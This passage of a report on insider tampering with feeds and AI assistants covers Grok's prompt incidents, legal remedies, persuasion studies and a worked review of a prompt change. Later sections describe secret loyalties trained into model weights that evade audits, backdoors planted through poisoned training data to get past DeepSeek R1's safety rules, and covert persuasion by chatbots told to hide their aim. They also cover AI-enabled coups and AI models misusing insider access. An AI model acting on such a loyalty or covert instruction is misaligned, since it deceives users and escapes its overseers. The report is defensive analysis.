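No one has reported that a rogue employee was involved in that episode, and xAI's promise referred to Grok's "answers", which might not cover images. But a team working around the clock would almost certainly have noticed output on this scale. Either the team no longer existed in the promised form, or it saw the images and could not get the feature restricted quickly. A monitoring team needs the power to switch off a feature without waiting for an executive who may want to keep it running.

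### Later cases

xAI does not appear to have admitted another unauthorised prompt change by early December 2026, and no similar admission by another AI company seems to be on record. This is weak evidence that such changes have stopped. A company has little reason to announce one that nobody noticed, and an instruction with a well-chosen condition could run for months without producing an odd reply.

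Investigators could also suspect tampering where there was none, because an assistant can favour its owner without anyone having interfered. In July 2025 Willison and others watched Grok 4 search X for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. If xAI's explanation is right, there was no culprit to find, and an audit log would have shown no suspicious edit.

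## Judging a company's explanation and holding people to account

A company has a reason to blame a rogue employee whether or not one was responsible, because the usual alternative explanation is that management wanted the change. xAI's statement that an "unauthorized modification" caused Grok's replies about South Africa is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a Perch employee acted alone and that a manager ordered the change. Suppose also that Perch would blame a lone employee 90 per cent of the time if the employee did act alone, and 60 per cent of the time if a manager gave the order. If Perch blames a lone employee, the reader should raise their estimate that the employee acted alone from 50 to only 60 per cent. Now suppose that half of truthful companies get an outsider to confirm their account from internal records, while only 2 per cent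 of untruthful ones manage to. Confirmation would raise the estimate to 97 per cent. A lack of confirmation would lower it to 43 per cent, a modest drop because many truthful companies also keep their records private.

### A test for the rogue-employee claim

1. **A dated record of the change.** The company should say when the change went live and when somebody reversed it. Outsiders can then check which posts or replies it could have caused.
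2. **The permission used.** The remedy depends on this, and a company can disclose it without naming anybody.
3. **The approval step skipped.** "Unauthorised" means little unless a rule required approval. If there was no such rule, the company had in effect left the decision to whoever had access.
4. **Evidence on who requested it.** An audit log identifies the account that made the change, but the request may have come in a meeting or a message. The company should say whether it looked for a request from a manager, and where.
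5. **A stable explanation.** Small corrections are normal in the first few hours. If a mistake turns into a deliberate act, the company was probably guessing the first time.
6. **Consequences for the person.** A company that has found sabotage would normally remove the person's access. This is weak evidence, because a company can also punish somebody for following an order.
7. **Confirmation by someone outside the company.** An auditor, court or regulator can read internal records. Archived pages and measurements of feeds can usually confirm what changed, but not who wanted it.

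Outside confirmation and evidence about requests deserve the most weight, since management could supply everything else while hiding its own part. The table applies the test to four cases. In two of them the company didn't blame a subordinate, but the same questions help judge what it said.

| | Reddit, 2016 | Twitter, 2017 | Twitter, 2023 | Grok, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's explanation | The chief executive edited the comments | A support worker deactivated the account on their last day | No boost above normal levels; a bug promoted replies | Somebody made an unauthorised change to the prompt |
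| Dated record | None published; users had an archived copy | Length of the outage, but not when the worker acted | None published; a leaked message gives a time | Time of the change, but not of its reversal |
| Permission used | Not explained | Customer support access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Approval skipped | Not disclosed | Apparently none required | Not disclosed | Code review, but not how |
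| Who requested it | Huffman said he acted himself | Not addressed; the worker cited a user's report | Musk, according to leaks; he denied an abnormal boost | Not disclosed |
| Stable explanation | Yes | No, it began as "human error" | Mostly, but with few details | Yes, but xAI issued only one statement |
| Consequences | He promised to limit his own access | None announced; he was already leaving | None known, except a threat against the alleged leaker | Not disclosed |
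| Outside confirmation | The archive confirms the edits | The worker came forward, and two sources confirmed his identity | Feed data support special treatment, but not its size | None on who did it or why |
| Rival explanation still open | There were other edits that nobody noticed | He made a mistake, or a later check failed | Engineers were repairing a fault that hid Musk's posts | A manager asked for it, or an intruder used a stolen login |

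Twitter's claim in 2017 is much better supported than xAI's in 2025, mainly because the Twitter worker spoke to reporters. Twitter itself disclosed very little, and xAI disclosed somewhat more. xAI's explanation is plausible and nothing public contradicts it, but outsiders have only the company's word that the change was unauthorised.

### Names and blame

A company may have good reasons to withhold an employee's name. Strangers might threaten the employee, particularly if the incident involved a president or a racial conspiracy theory. The company might also have blamed the wrong person if an intruder used an employee's stolen password. Employment law or a continuing police investigation may limit what it can say. Naming the people who hold powerful tools also helps future intruders choose whom to target. Staff who expect public shaming are also less likely to report their own mistakes.

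None of these reasons applies to the rest of the test. Perch could announce that an engineer used production access to edit Wren's prompt at 3:15 a.m., that the review software didn't block the edit, and that staff restored the old prompt at 9:40. It could add that it searched the engineer's messages and found no request from a manager, and that an outside firm read the same records. Readers would learn nearly everything they needed without learning who the engineer was.

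Blaming an individual can also protect managers when the accusation is true. Twitter staff had discussed a "2 keys" rule for prominent accounts before the contractor acted in 2017, so the act resulted partly from a decision the company had put off. In February 2025, Babuschkin's remark about the employee's past at OpenAI similarly directed readers' attention to a rival company rather than to xAI's review. An employee who was following orders may be unable to say so publicly without risking their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

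### Misusing a tool and breaking in

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether someone exceeds their access by using it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work.

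The court ruled 6–3 that Van Buren had not committed this offence. Under its reading, people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases. The database was open to Van Buren, so his motive made no difference. The majority worried that the opposite reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer. The dissenting judges compared him to a valet who may park a car but not take it for a joyride.

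Under *Van Buren*, the access offence probably doesn't cover the support worker who suspends his former landlord's account, though it does cover the stranger who logs in with a contractor's stolen password.

The US Department of Justice took a similar position after the ruling, as Kaufman & Canoles' *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* explains. Under the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, dated May 2022, prosecutors should bring an "exceeds authorized access" case only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant entered one that was closed to them. It isn't enough to prove that somebody misused information or services they were authorised to obtain. The policy makes a narrow exception for written rules that ban a person from a particular file or account in all circumstances.

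A company's technical controls can therefore affect whether an employee has committed a crime. If Perch's handbook tells support workers to open only the accounts on their tickets, but the software lets them open any account, a worker who opens a singer's account without a ticket has broken a workplace rule but probably not this law. If the software blocks the singer's account and the worker gets around the block, prosecutors have a much stronger case.

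### The separate offence of causing damage

The same Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and insiders can commit this offence even if they were authorised to access the system. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, Judge Costa (2017) explained how the offence applies to staff. Thomas ran computer operations at ClickMotive, a software and web hosting company, and had full access to its network. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, diverting executives' email and stopping alerts from reaching colleagues. He also changed a setting so that staff would lose remote access the next time somebody restarted the system. The repairs cost more than $130,000.

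Thomas argued that deleting files was part of his job, so he had permission to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that he needed permission for the particular act of damage. ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, but the court said judges could look at how a company expected its systems to be used, so an employer doesn't need a written rule against every form of sabotage.

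Thomas was sentenced to the four months he had already spent in custody, followed by three years of supervision, and had to repay about $131,000. Penalties can be much harsher. Weiner (2025) reports that a former developer at Eaton Corporation faced up to ten years in prison after he was convicted of planting a "kill switch" that went off when the company let him go.

The contractor who deactivated Trump's account is a harder case. Taking an account offline impairs its availability, and Twitter plainly hadn't wanted him to do it. But prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to cause damage, and he said he hadn't expected the account to go down. At Thomas's trial, witnesses testified that his changes didn't look like troubleshooting or a beginner's errors, but a single button press looks the same whether it is a mistake or sabotage. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him.

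The offence also seems to fit removing posts or accounts better than promoting them. A TikTok employee who heats a friend's video leaves every file intact and every account available, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the extra views impaired the integrity of the feed. *Thomas* comes from an appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so courts in California, where most of these companies have been based, may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

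### What US regulators can order

Regulators mostly act against the company rather than the employee. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, including false promises about security. Its settlement with Twitter over the 2009 intrusions required the company to set up a security programme and have it independently assessed every other year for ten years. The order also barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading users about how it protected their private information.

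The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks an order. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the government accused it of targeting advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security.

An order of this kind can provide the outside confirmation that most of the cases in the table lacked. But it comes after a failure, and the assessor checks only what the order covers. An assessor of Twitter's security programme would have had no particular reason to look for a boost to the owner's posts.

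### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* gives large platforms duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order or prominence. Because the definition includes partly automated systems, a company can't take its feed outside these rules by having staff choose some of the posts.

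Article 27, in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires platforms to explain their feeds in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Stricter duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold explained in the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Under Article 34, these companies must assess "systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The companies must also assess these risks before introducing a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on them.

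Article 34 also requires platforms to consider how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects the risks. Its examples, inauthentic use and automated exploitation, sound like the work of outsiders, but the wording doesn't exclude staff. A platform that has already caught employees misusing a boosting tool would struggle to justify leaving staff out.

Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks. The options include better testing, documentation and supervision, so two-person approval and audit logs could qualify, but the Act requires neither. Each year the company must also pay for an independent audit and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. An auditor may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the audit opinion isn't fully positive, the company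 has a month to say how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It has begun to apply the risk duties to the design of feeds. In November 2026 it criticised TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards for a feed that keeps showing people more of the same harmful material (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest the finding, which concerns the automatic system and not posts chosen by staff.

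Enforcement can be slow to improve outside scrutiny of a platform, as X's case shows. The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X then promised in its action plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop using its terms to forbid them from collecting it automatically. The board of national regulators thought X's audit measures, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway in July 2026, clarified several points and gave X six months to carry it out.

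### The French investigation of X

French prosecutors are treating the alleged manipulation of X's algorithm as a possible crime. They received two complaints about X in January 2025. The Irish Times' *X slams French criminal probe over alleged algorithm manipulation* (2025) reports that the complaints came from a lawmaker and an unnamed senior official, who alleged interference in elections and other political issues. On 9 July the Paris prosecutor's office ordered the national gendarmerie to investigate both companies and individuals, according to heise online's *Manipulation*. The office announced the order two days later.

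Prosecutors named two suspected offences, each allegedly committed by an organised group: tampering with the operation of an automated data processing system and fraudulently extracting data from such a system. AP's *X Says French Accusations of Data Tampering and Fraud are Politically Motivated* (2025) notes that these offences can carry up to ten years in prison and that prosecutors gave few details. Prosecutors have not publicly identified a particular ranking change, its date or who ordered it, so their allegations would not yet do well on the test above either.

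X said it "categorically denies" the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated. Free Malaysia Today's *X calls French foreign interference probe ‘politically motivated’* (2025) reports that X also refused to hand over its recommendation algorithm and real-time data, and said it had a legal right to refuse. A company may have legitimate reasons to protect its code and users' data, but the refusal kept investigators from records that could have supported X's denial.

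In November 2025 prosecutors widened the case to include Grok's output, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France*. They searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* reports that the suspected offences by then included complicity in spreading sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes and denial of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors asked Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from 2023 to 2025, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April.

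Musk didn't appear. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings under formal investigation. In France, judges can do this when there is serious or consistent evidence that a suspect took part in an offence. Being under formal investigation doesn't mean the suspect will stand trial. If Musk and Yaccarino ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

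The judges do not appear to have granted the request by early December 2026. In late August, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book. A prosecutor's public calls for action in an open case may make it easier for X to argue that the case is political.

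### Whether the rules reach an owner's order

The US offences depend on whether the person had permission, which an owner can usually give. If Musk ordered the 2023 boost, he and the engineers who built it had the company's authorisation. Huffman answered to a board, but the board is not known to have treated his edits as damage to Reddit's system. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are often protected speech, so a law that stopped owners from promoting themselves would probably face a constitutional challenge. The FTC could still act if a company deceived users about what it was doing, and deception is easier to prove when the company has made a specific promise.

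The Digital Services Act applies more easily to an owner's order because its duties fall on the company, whoever made the decision. The Act doesn't forbid a company to favour its owner, but a permanent rule that multiplied one person's ranking score by 1,000 would very likely be among the feed's most significant criteria, which the company must disclose. A boost that lasted a few days might go unnoticed between annual assessments, unless the company should have recognised a critical risk beforehand.

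The French case could go further and make an owner personally liable. But tampering with a data system is normally something an intruder or a disloyal employee does to somebody else's system, and X can argue that a company is entitled to change its own software. Prosecutors might reply that secretly distorting a service people rely on is tampering, no matter who owns it. It will remain uncertain whether the offence covers an owner's ranking choices until a French court decides.

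### Whether they reach an assistant's instructions

An employee who secretly rewrites a system prompt may commit the US offence of damaging a computer without authorization, since the edit arguably impairs the assistant's integrity. No court appears to have decided this. The offence would not apply if the company had approved the new instruction, as xAI very probably had in July 2025.

How the EU's Digital Services Act applies to an assistant depends largely on where people use it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public at their request. A private conversation in Grok's own app doesn't fit that definition well, although an assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine. The Act covers Grok's public replies on X much more clearly, because Article 34 includes a platform's "related systems".

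The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation of Grok on X after the flood of sexualised images that January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok's features, and whether it submitted a special report before introducing them. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included all three versions of Grok because each is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission can impose temporary measures while it investigates, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. It had not announced a final decision by early December.

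Even if the Commission agrees with Vergnolle, X would not necessarily have to assess every new line in Grok's prompt. The duty to assess in advance covers features with a critical impact on risk, and X could argue that a line in a prompt isn't a feature. Article 27 also doesn't clearly require a company to publish an assistant's prompt, since it applies to systems that recommend or rank content.

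That distinction may soon matter less on X. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that the Commission has also extended its older investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the company's planned switch to one based on Grok. If written instructions tell Grok which posts to favour, they would be part of the recommender system, and X would have to disclose the most important ones.

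## What carries over from platforms to AI assistants

Most documented cases of staff tampering come from social media, so a company that wants to protect an AI assistant has to work out which lessons from those cases apply. Some apply almost unchanged. Others apply less directly because they depended on the public being able to see what had happened, and most conversations with an assistant are private.

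### Comparing a feed with an assistant

One change to a platform or an assistant can reach every user. Boosting a post on a platform shows it to people who did nothing except open the app, whereas most instructions to an assistant matter only when a user raises the subject. A line about bread in Wren's system prompt, for example, goes into every conversation but changes only a few.

A boost changes whose posts people see, but each post still contains its author's words, and anyone who disagrees can reply underneath. A prompt edit changes the answers the company's own product gives, and usually only one person reads each answer. Huffman's edits at Reddit were closer to a prompt edit because he changed the words themselves, but he did so on a public page that users had archived.

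Engineers can usually reverse either change within minutes of finding it. But an assistant's earlier replies remain part of an open conversation, and the model processes them again before it writes the next one. A false claim from before the rollback can therefore influence answers after it. Perch would need to end the affected conversations or warn the people in them. If Wren saves notes about each user for later conversations, those could preserve the claim for longer.

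The documented cases give some idea of how quickly people notice. The table covers those with a published figure for reach or duration.

| Case | Reach | Duration | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's account, 2017 | One account with nearly 42 million followers | 11 minutes | The account disappeared |
| Reddit comments, 2016 | Comments on one forum | About an hour | Users had an archived copy |
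| Grok, May 2025 | Replies on any subject; number unknown | Several hours | Replies were off topic |
| Grok, July 2025 | Mainly replies in provocative threads; number unknown | xAI removed an instruction the same day | Replies praised Hitler |
| Twitter hijacking, 2020 | About 130 accounts targeted, 45 used to tweet | Almost nine hours before the celebrity scam began | Famous accounts posted a scam |
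| Boost for Musk, 2023 | Over 90 per cent of his followers, by one internal estimate | Unusually high views for about four days | His posts filled users' feeds |
| Twitter's favoured accounts, 2023 | About 35 accounts | At least a month or so | A leak |
| TikTok heating | 1–2 per cent of daily video views, by an internal document | Not disclosed | A leak |

Users noticed the first six themselves, and none of those had an obvious effect for more than about four days. Outsiders learned of the last two only because staff talked to reporters.

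Both Grok cases involved the @grok account, which replies in public, so they may not show that people notice tampering with an assistant as quickly as tampering with a feed. Somebody who got a strange answer about South Africa could see that other people were getting one too. In a private conversation, the same person might have decided that the assistant had misunderstood the question.

### Why the known cases are mostly clumsy

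A case becomes public only if somebody notices it and tells others, so the public record overrepresents crude acts. Suppose staff make 100 improper changes. Twenty are crude, and each has a 90 per cent chance of becoming public. The other 80 are careful, and each has a 5 per cent chance. The public would hear about 18 crude changes and 4 careful ones, and would conclude that about four-fifths of improper changes are crude when the true share is one-fifth.

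Nobody knows the real proportions. Careful tampering may be rare, since it takes patience and often brings no immediate reward. But the known cases can't show that it's rare, because they would look much the same if it were common.

The durations in the table are misleading for the same reason. A change that nobody has found doesn't appear there, and it may still be running.

The record also makes some companies look worse than others. xAI accounts for three of the best-known prompt incidents, partly because its assistant answers in public and can display its reasoning. A similar edit to a rival assistant that answers only in private could have gone unnoticed, because users would not have seen each other's answers. xAI may well have had weaker controls, but the number of incidents alone is poor evidence of that.

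A company that plans only for the known cases will spend its money on alarms for strange output. Alarms are worth having, but they miss a careful insider whose instruction produces ordinary-looking answers. Two-person approval and an audit log work better against that person because they apply to the change itself, whether or not its results look odd.

### Lessons that transfer

Restricting access helps protect AI assistants for the same reason it helps protect platforms. If fewer people can edit a system prompt, fewer can misuse it, sell access to it or lose a password that opens it. But the prompt is only one way to tamper with an assistant. Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior researchers and engineers who train models attract less attention than executives but have direct access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also suspect that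 companies check the private examples used late in training less carefully than text from the public internet, because the companies expect attackers to come from outside.

Weak exit controls would be just as dangerous for AI assistants. No public case involves an employee rewriting an assistant's prompt on their last day, but nothing about an assistant would make that harder than deactivating an account. A company could remove prompt access before an employee's last shift as easily as Twitter could have removed the ability to deactivate accounts. This would protect training data much less, because an employee can plant examples months before resigning, and the company may train its next model on them after the employee has gone.

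The closest parallel is owners who aren't bound by their company's rules, and assistants probably make that problem worse. Roughly 80 people worked on increasing Musk's reach, and any of them could have talked to a reporter, whereas one person can add a sentence to an assistant's prompt. AI agents with permissions like those of staff can now make such changes too, so *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats AI models as insiders that might misuse the access a company has given them.

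An owner can also describe a slanted prompt as editorial policy, sometimes fairly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that news networks and social media platforms already impose an editorial line on their staff or content, and that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is unclear even in human organisations. As with feeds, much depends on whether the owner tells users about the slant.

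### Private answers

Researchers could measure the boost for Musk because every user had a chronological feed to compare with the ranked one. An assistant has no equivalent. Two people who ask Wren about bread may get different answers because they worded the question differently, because Wren has different information about them, or by chance.

Investigators do have one advantage with an assistant, because they can ask it the same question as often as they like. Suppose Wren normally names the baker in 2 per cent of answers about where to buy bread, and a hidden instruction raises that to 10 per cent. An investigator who asks 200 times should expect 20 mentions instead of 4, a gap of about eight standard deviations. Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias in a model the least worrying kind of tampering because it shows up consistently, so anyone who asks enough political questions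 can find it.

This works only if the investigator asks about the right subject. Checking 5,000 subjects at 200 questions each would take a million questions. The investigator also needs answers from before the change for comparison. An investigator who tested from a new account with no history would miss an instruction that applied only to users in one town, or only to people who had mentioned a wedding. The company can search its conversation records for such patterns, but outsiders can't, and users have good reason not to want outsiders to.

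### Assistants that take actions

A feed can only influence what people decide to do. Many assistants now also buy things, send messages and write software for their users. If someone adds a line telling the assistant Wren to order flour from a friend's mill whenever a user asks it to restock a kitchen, the mill can get orders without anyone persuading the user to choose it.

Rollback is also much less complete. Restoring the prompt stops the next order but doesn't return the flour, recall an email or fix a flaw in a program a customer has already installed. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario in which intruders tamper with a widely used coding model. The developer finds out nine months later, and by then every system updated with the model's code is suspect.

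Perch would therefore need to log what Wren did as well as what it wrote, along with the version of the prompt in force at the time. Staff could then find the users affected by a bad instruction and tell them which orders or files to check. Platforms seldom had to do anything like this. The nearest case is the 2020 hijacking, where restoring the accounts did not help people who had already sent bitcoin.

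### Can a hidden instruction change people's minds?

The most common fear about a subtle prompt edit is that it could shift public opinion without anyone noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something very close to this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

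Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The large effect fits earlier research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people including champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations, and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. The evidence suggests that the advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and message length.

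This may help explain why the covert chatbot did so badly. A chatbot that has to hide what it is doing can't deliver a page of arguments to somebody who asked for help with a budget. It also has to wait for the subject to come up, and many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The 1-point figure is an average over everybody in the group, including anyone who never raised the subject. This is the right average for judging a prompt edit, since the person who makes the edit can't choose what users ask about either. An instruction to raise the subject regardless would reach more people, but Grok's replies about South Africa show how quickly users would notice.

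The 1-point effect is an estimate. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. The true effect could still be zero or a few points, but it is very unlikely to be near 21.

Some of the larger effect probably fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of one persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the 21 points faded as much, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than covert argument achieved in twice the time.

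### Small effects on large populations

A 1-point effect could still matter if enough people used the assistant. Suppose 10 million voters use Wren, and half of them oppose a tax that Perch's chief executive favours. If covert argument persuades 1 per cent of those 5 million to support the tax, 50,000 people change their minds. The gap between the two sides moves by 100,000, or 1 per cent of the voters, enough to decide only a very close vote.

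Even that depends on several things the experiment didn't measure. It recorded survey answers, not votes, and covered one economic policy for eight weeks. People may be easier to persuade on subjects they know little about, or over several years, and harder to persuade during a campaign, when they hear arguments from all sides.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. The result for covert argument supports this view, because it suggests that studies which assign people to a persuasive conversation exaggerate how much persuasion happens when people can choose. The experiment is better evidence on covert persuasion than the lack of known cases, since a successful case would be hard to spot.

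### Purchases and other choices

Someone who tampers with an assistant may want to sell something rather than change anyone's politics, and the evidence on selling is much less reassuring. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose a book from a catalogue in which one title in five was secretly sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4 per cent of people using an ordinary search page that ranked those books higher, and by 61.2 per cent of people using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

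Another group used a chatbot instructed to hide what it was doing. Of this group, 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book, so concealment reduced the chatbot's effect above the 20 per cent expected by chance by about half. The chatbot was still far more effective than the search page, and only 14.6 per cent of the group reported noticing any bias.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found a similar weakness in financial decisions. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points.

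These effects are probably larger than the political one because everybody in the two experiments had to make the choice, few can have had a settled opinion about it, and they decided immediately. A user who asks Wren where to buy bread is in much the same position. The employee who adds a line favouring the baker may therefore have far more influence than the chief executive who adds one about a tax.

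Disclosure helps if it is specific enough. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a card, shown before the conversation, that gives the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The card reduced the estimated persuasive effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simple label again did little. Books and policies differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it supports publishing the prompts themselves instead of a general notice that instructions exist. However, the card, like xAI's published prompts, shows only what the company chooses to include.

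### A prompt edit and a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty can produce the same slanted answer as a prompt edit, but it is in the model's weights, which training has adjusted to favour somebody.

| | Prompt edit | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Anyone who can change the live prompt | Someone who can influence the training data or replace the model |
| When it takes effect | With the next reply | When the company puts the altered model into service |
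| Where the evidence is | In the prompt and its saved versions | In the training examples and the model's weights |
| How to remove it | Delete the line | Return to a clean model, or retrain |

Restoring an earlier system prompt does not remove a loyalty that was trained into the model, and restoring an earlier model helps only if that model doesn't have the loyalty. If the planted examples stay in the company's training data, each new model may learn the loyalty from them again. Comparing the deployed model's checksum with the approved model's would not catch a loyalty that was already there at approval, because the checksums would match.

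Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a loyalty from a broad bias and from a basic backdoor, which stays hidden until the model encounters a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A sophisticated loyalty needs no fixed trigger, because the model would judge when it could help its master without being caught. This makes it the hardest of the three to test for.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that secret loyalties in AI systems could help a small group seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough of them may refuse to take part to stop it. If AI systems did most of that work and were secretly loyal to one leader, far fewer people could refuse. The argument depends on institutions giving AI systems that much responsibility, and on the loyalty surviving every test.

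The evidence on the second condition is mixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) found that narrow loyalties mostly escaped outside testing but showed up in checks of the training data.

No company has publicly reported a secret loyalty in a model it released. The nearest case Banerjee and Aarne describe is a simpler backdoor from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. He didn't work for DeepSeek, so even careful control of its staff would not have stopped him.

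The platform cases offer little guidance on a model's loyalties. An investigator at Twitter could have looked for a list of accounts or a multiplier of 1,000, which anyone who read it would have understood. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so an AI company's best record of what happened is its training data and a log of who added each part. The company should keep both for as long as it uses the model or any successor trained on the same data.

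### Reviewing a proposed prompt change

Suppose a product manager at Perch submits this line for Wren's system prompt: "When users ask about the new bridge, rely on the council's summary and do not cite campaign websites." He explains that campaigners have published false cost figures. The town votes on the bridge in eight weeks, and both the council and Perch's chief executive support it. A reviewer could work through the five questions as follows.

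1. **Who is acting?** The request came from the manager's login, so the reviewer calls him to confirm that he sent it. She also asks where the idea came from. He says that the chief executive's office forwarded a complaint about Wren's answers. This doesn't make the request improper, but the reviewer adds it to the record.

2. **Are they allowed to do it?** The manager may propose changes, and Perch's rules require a second person to approve them. The reviewer reports to the chief executive's deputy. She therefore asks for another approver from the group that Perch's board has appointed for political subjects. Perch has also told users that Wren doesn't take sides in local votes, so the line needs to be consistent with that promise.

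3. **Which layer does it change?** It changes the system prompt. The line is also broader than the stated problem, which concerns wrong numbers and not campaign websites in general. The reviewer also reads the rest of the prompt and finds an older line that tells Wren to keep answers about local politics short. Together, the two lines could leave no room for objections to the bridge.

4. **How many people would it reach?** At about 100 replies a day on the bridge, Wren would give 5,600 before the vote. If each went to a different voter and half of those voters opposed the bridge, a 1-point effect would change 28 votes. A 21-point effect, like that of the openly persuasive conversation, would change 588. The first figure is probably closer, but voters who ask about the bridge may be looking for help to decide, so the reviewer can't dismiss the second. She then runs 200 questions about the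 bridge and 1,000 on other subjects through the old and new prompts. The other answers don't change. The share of bridge answers that mention any objection falls from 90 to 35 per cent.

5. **Would it be visible, and could Perch reverse it?** A user would see a tidy answer with an official source and have no way of knowing what was missing. Perch publishes Wren's prompt automatically, so a journalist could find the line, though perhaps not before the vote. Staff could restore the old prompt in seconds, but they could not take back answers that people had already used to decide.

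The reviewer rejects the line and suggests another: "When giving costs for the new bridge, name the source and date, and say where published figures disagree." With this line, 91 per cent of bridge answers in the same test mention an objection, and the false figures appear only alongside the council's. Both approvers accept it, set it to expire the day after the vote, and schedule the 200 questions to run against the live version every hour until then.

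If the chief executive still wants the original line, company policy may let her decide. In that case the reviewer records her refusal and the test results, and the published prompt lists the change under the chief executive's name.
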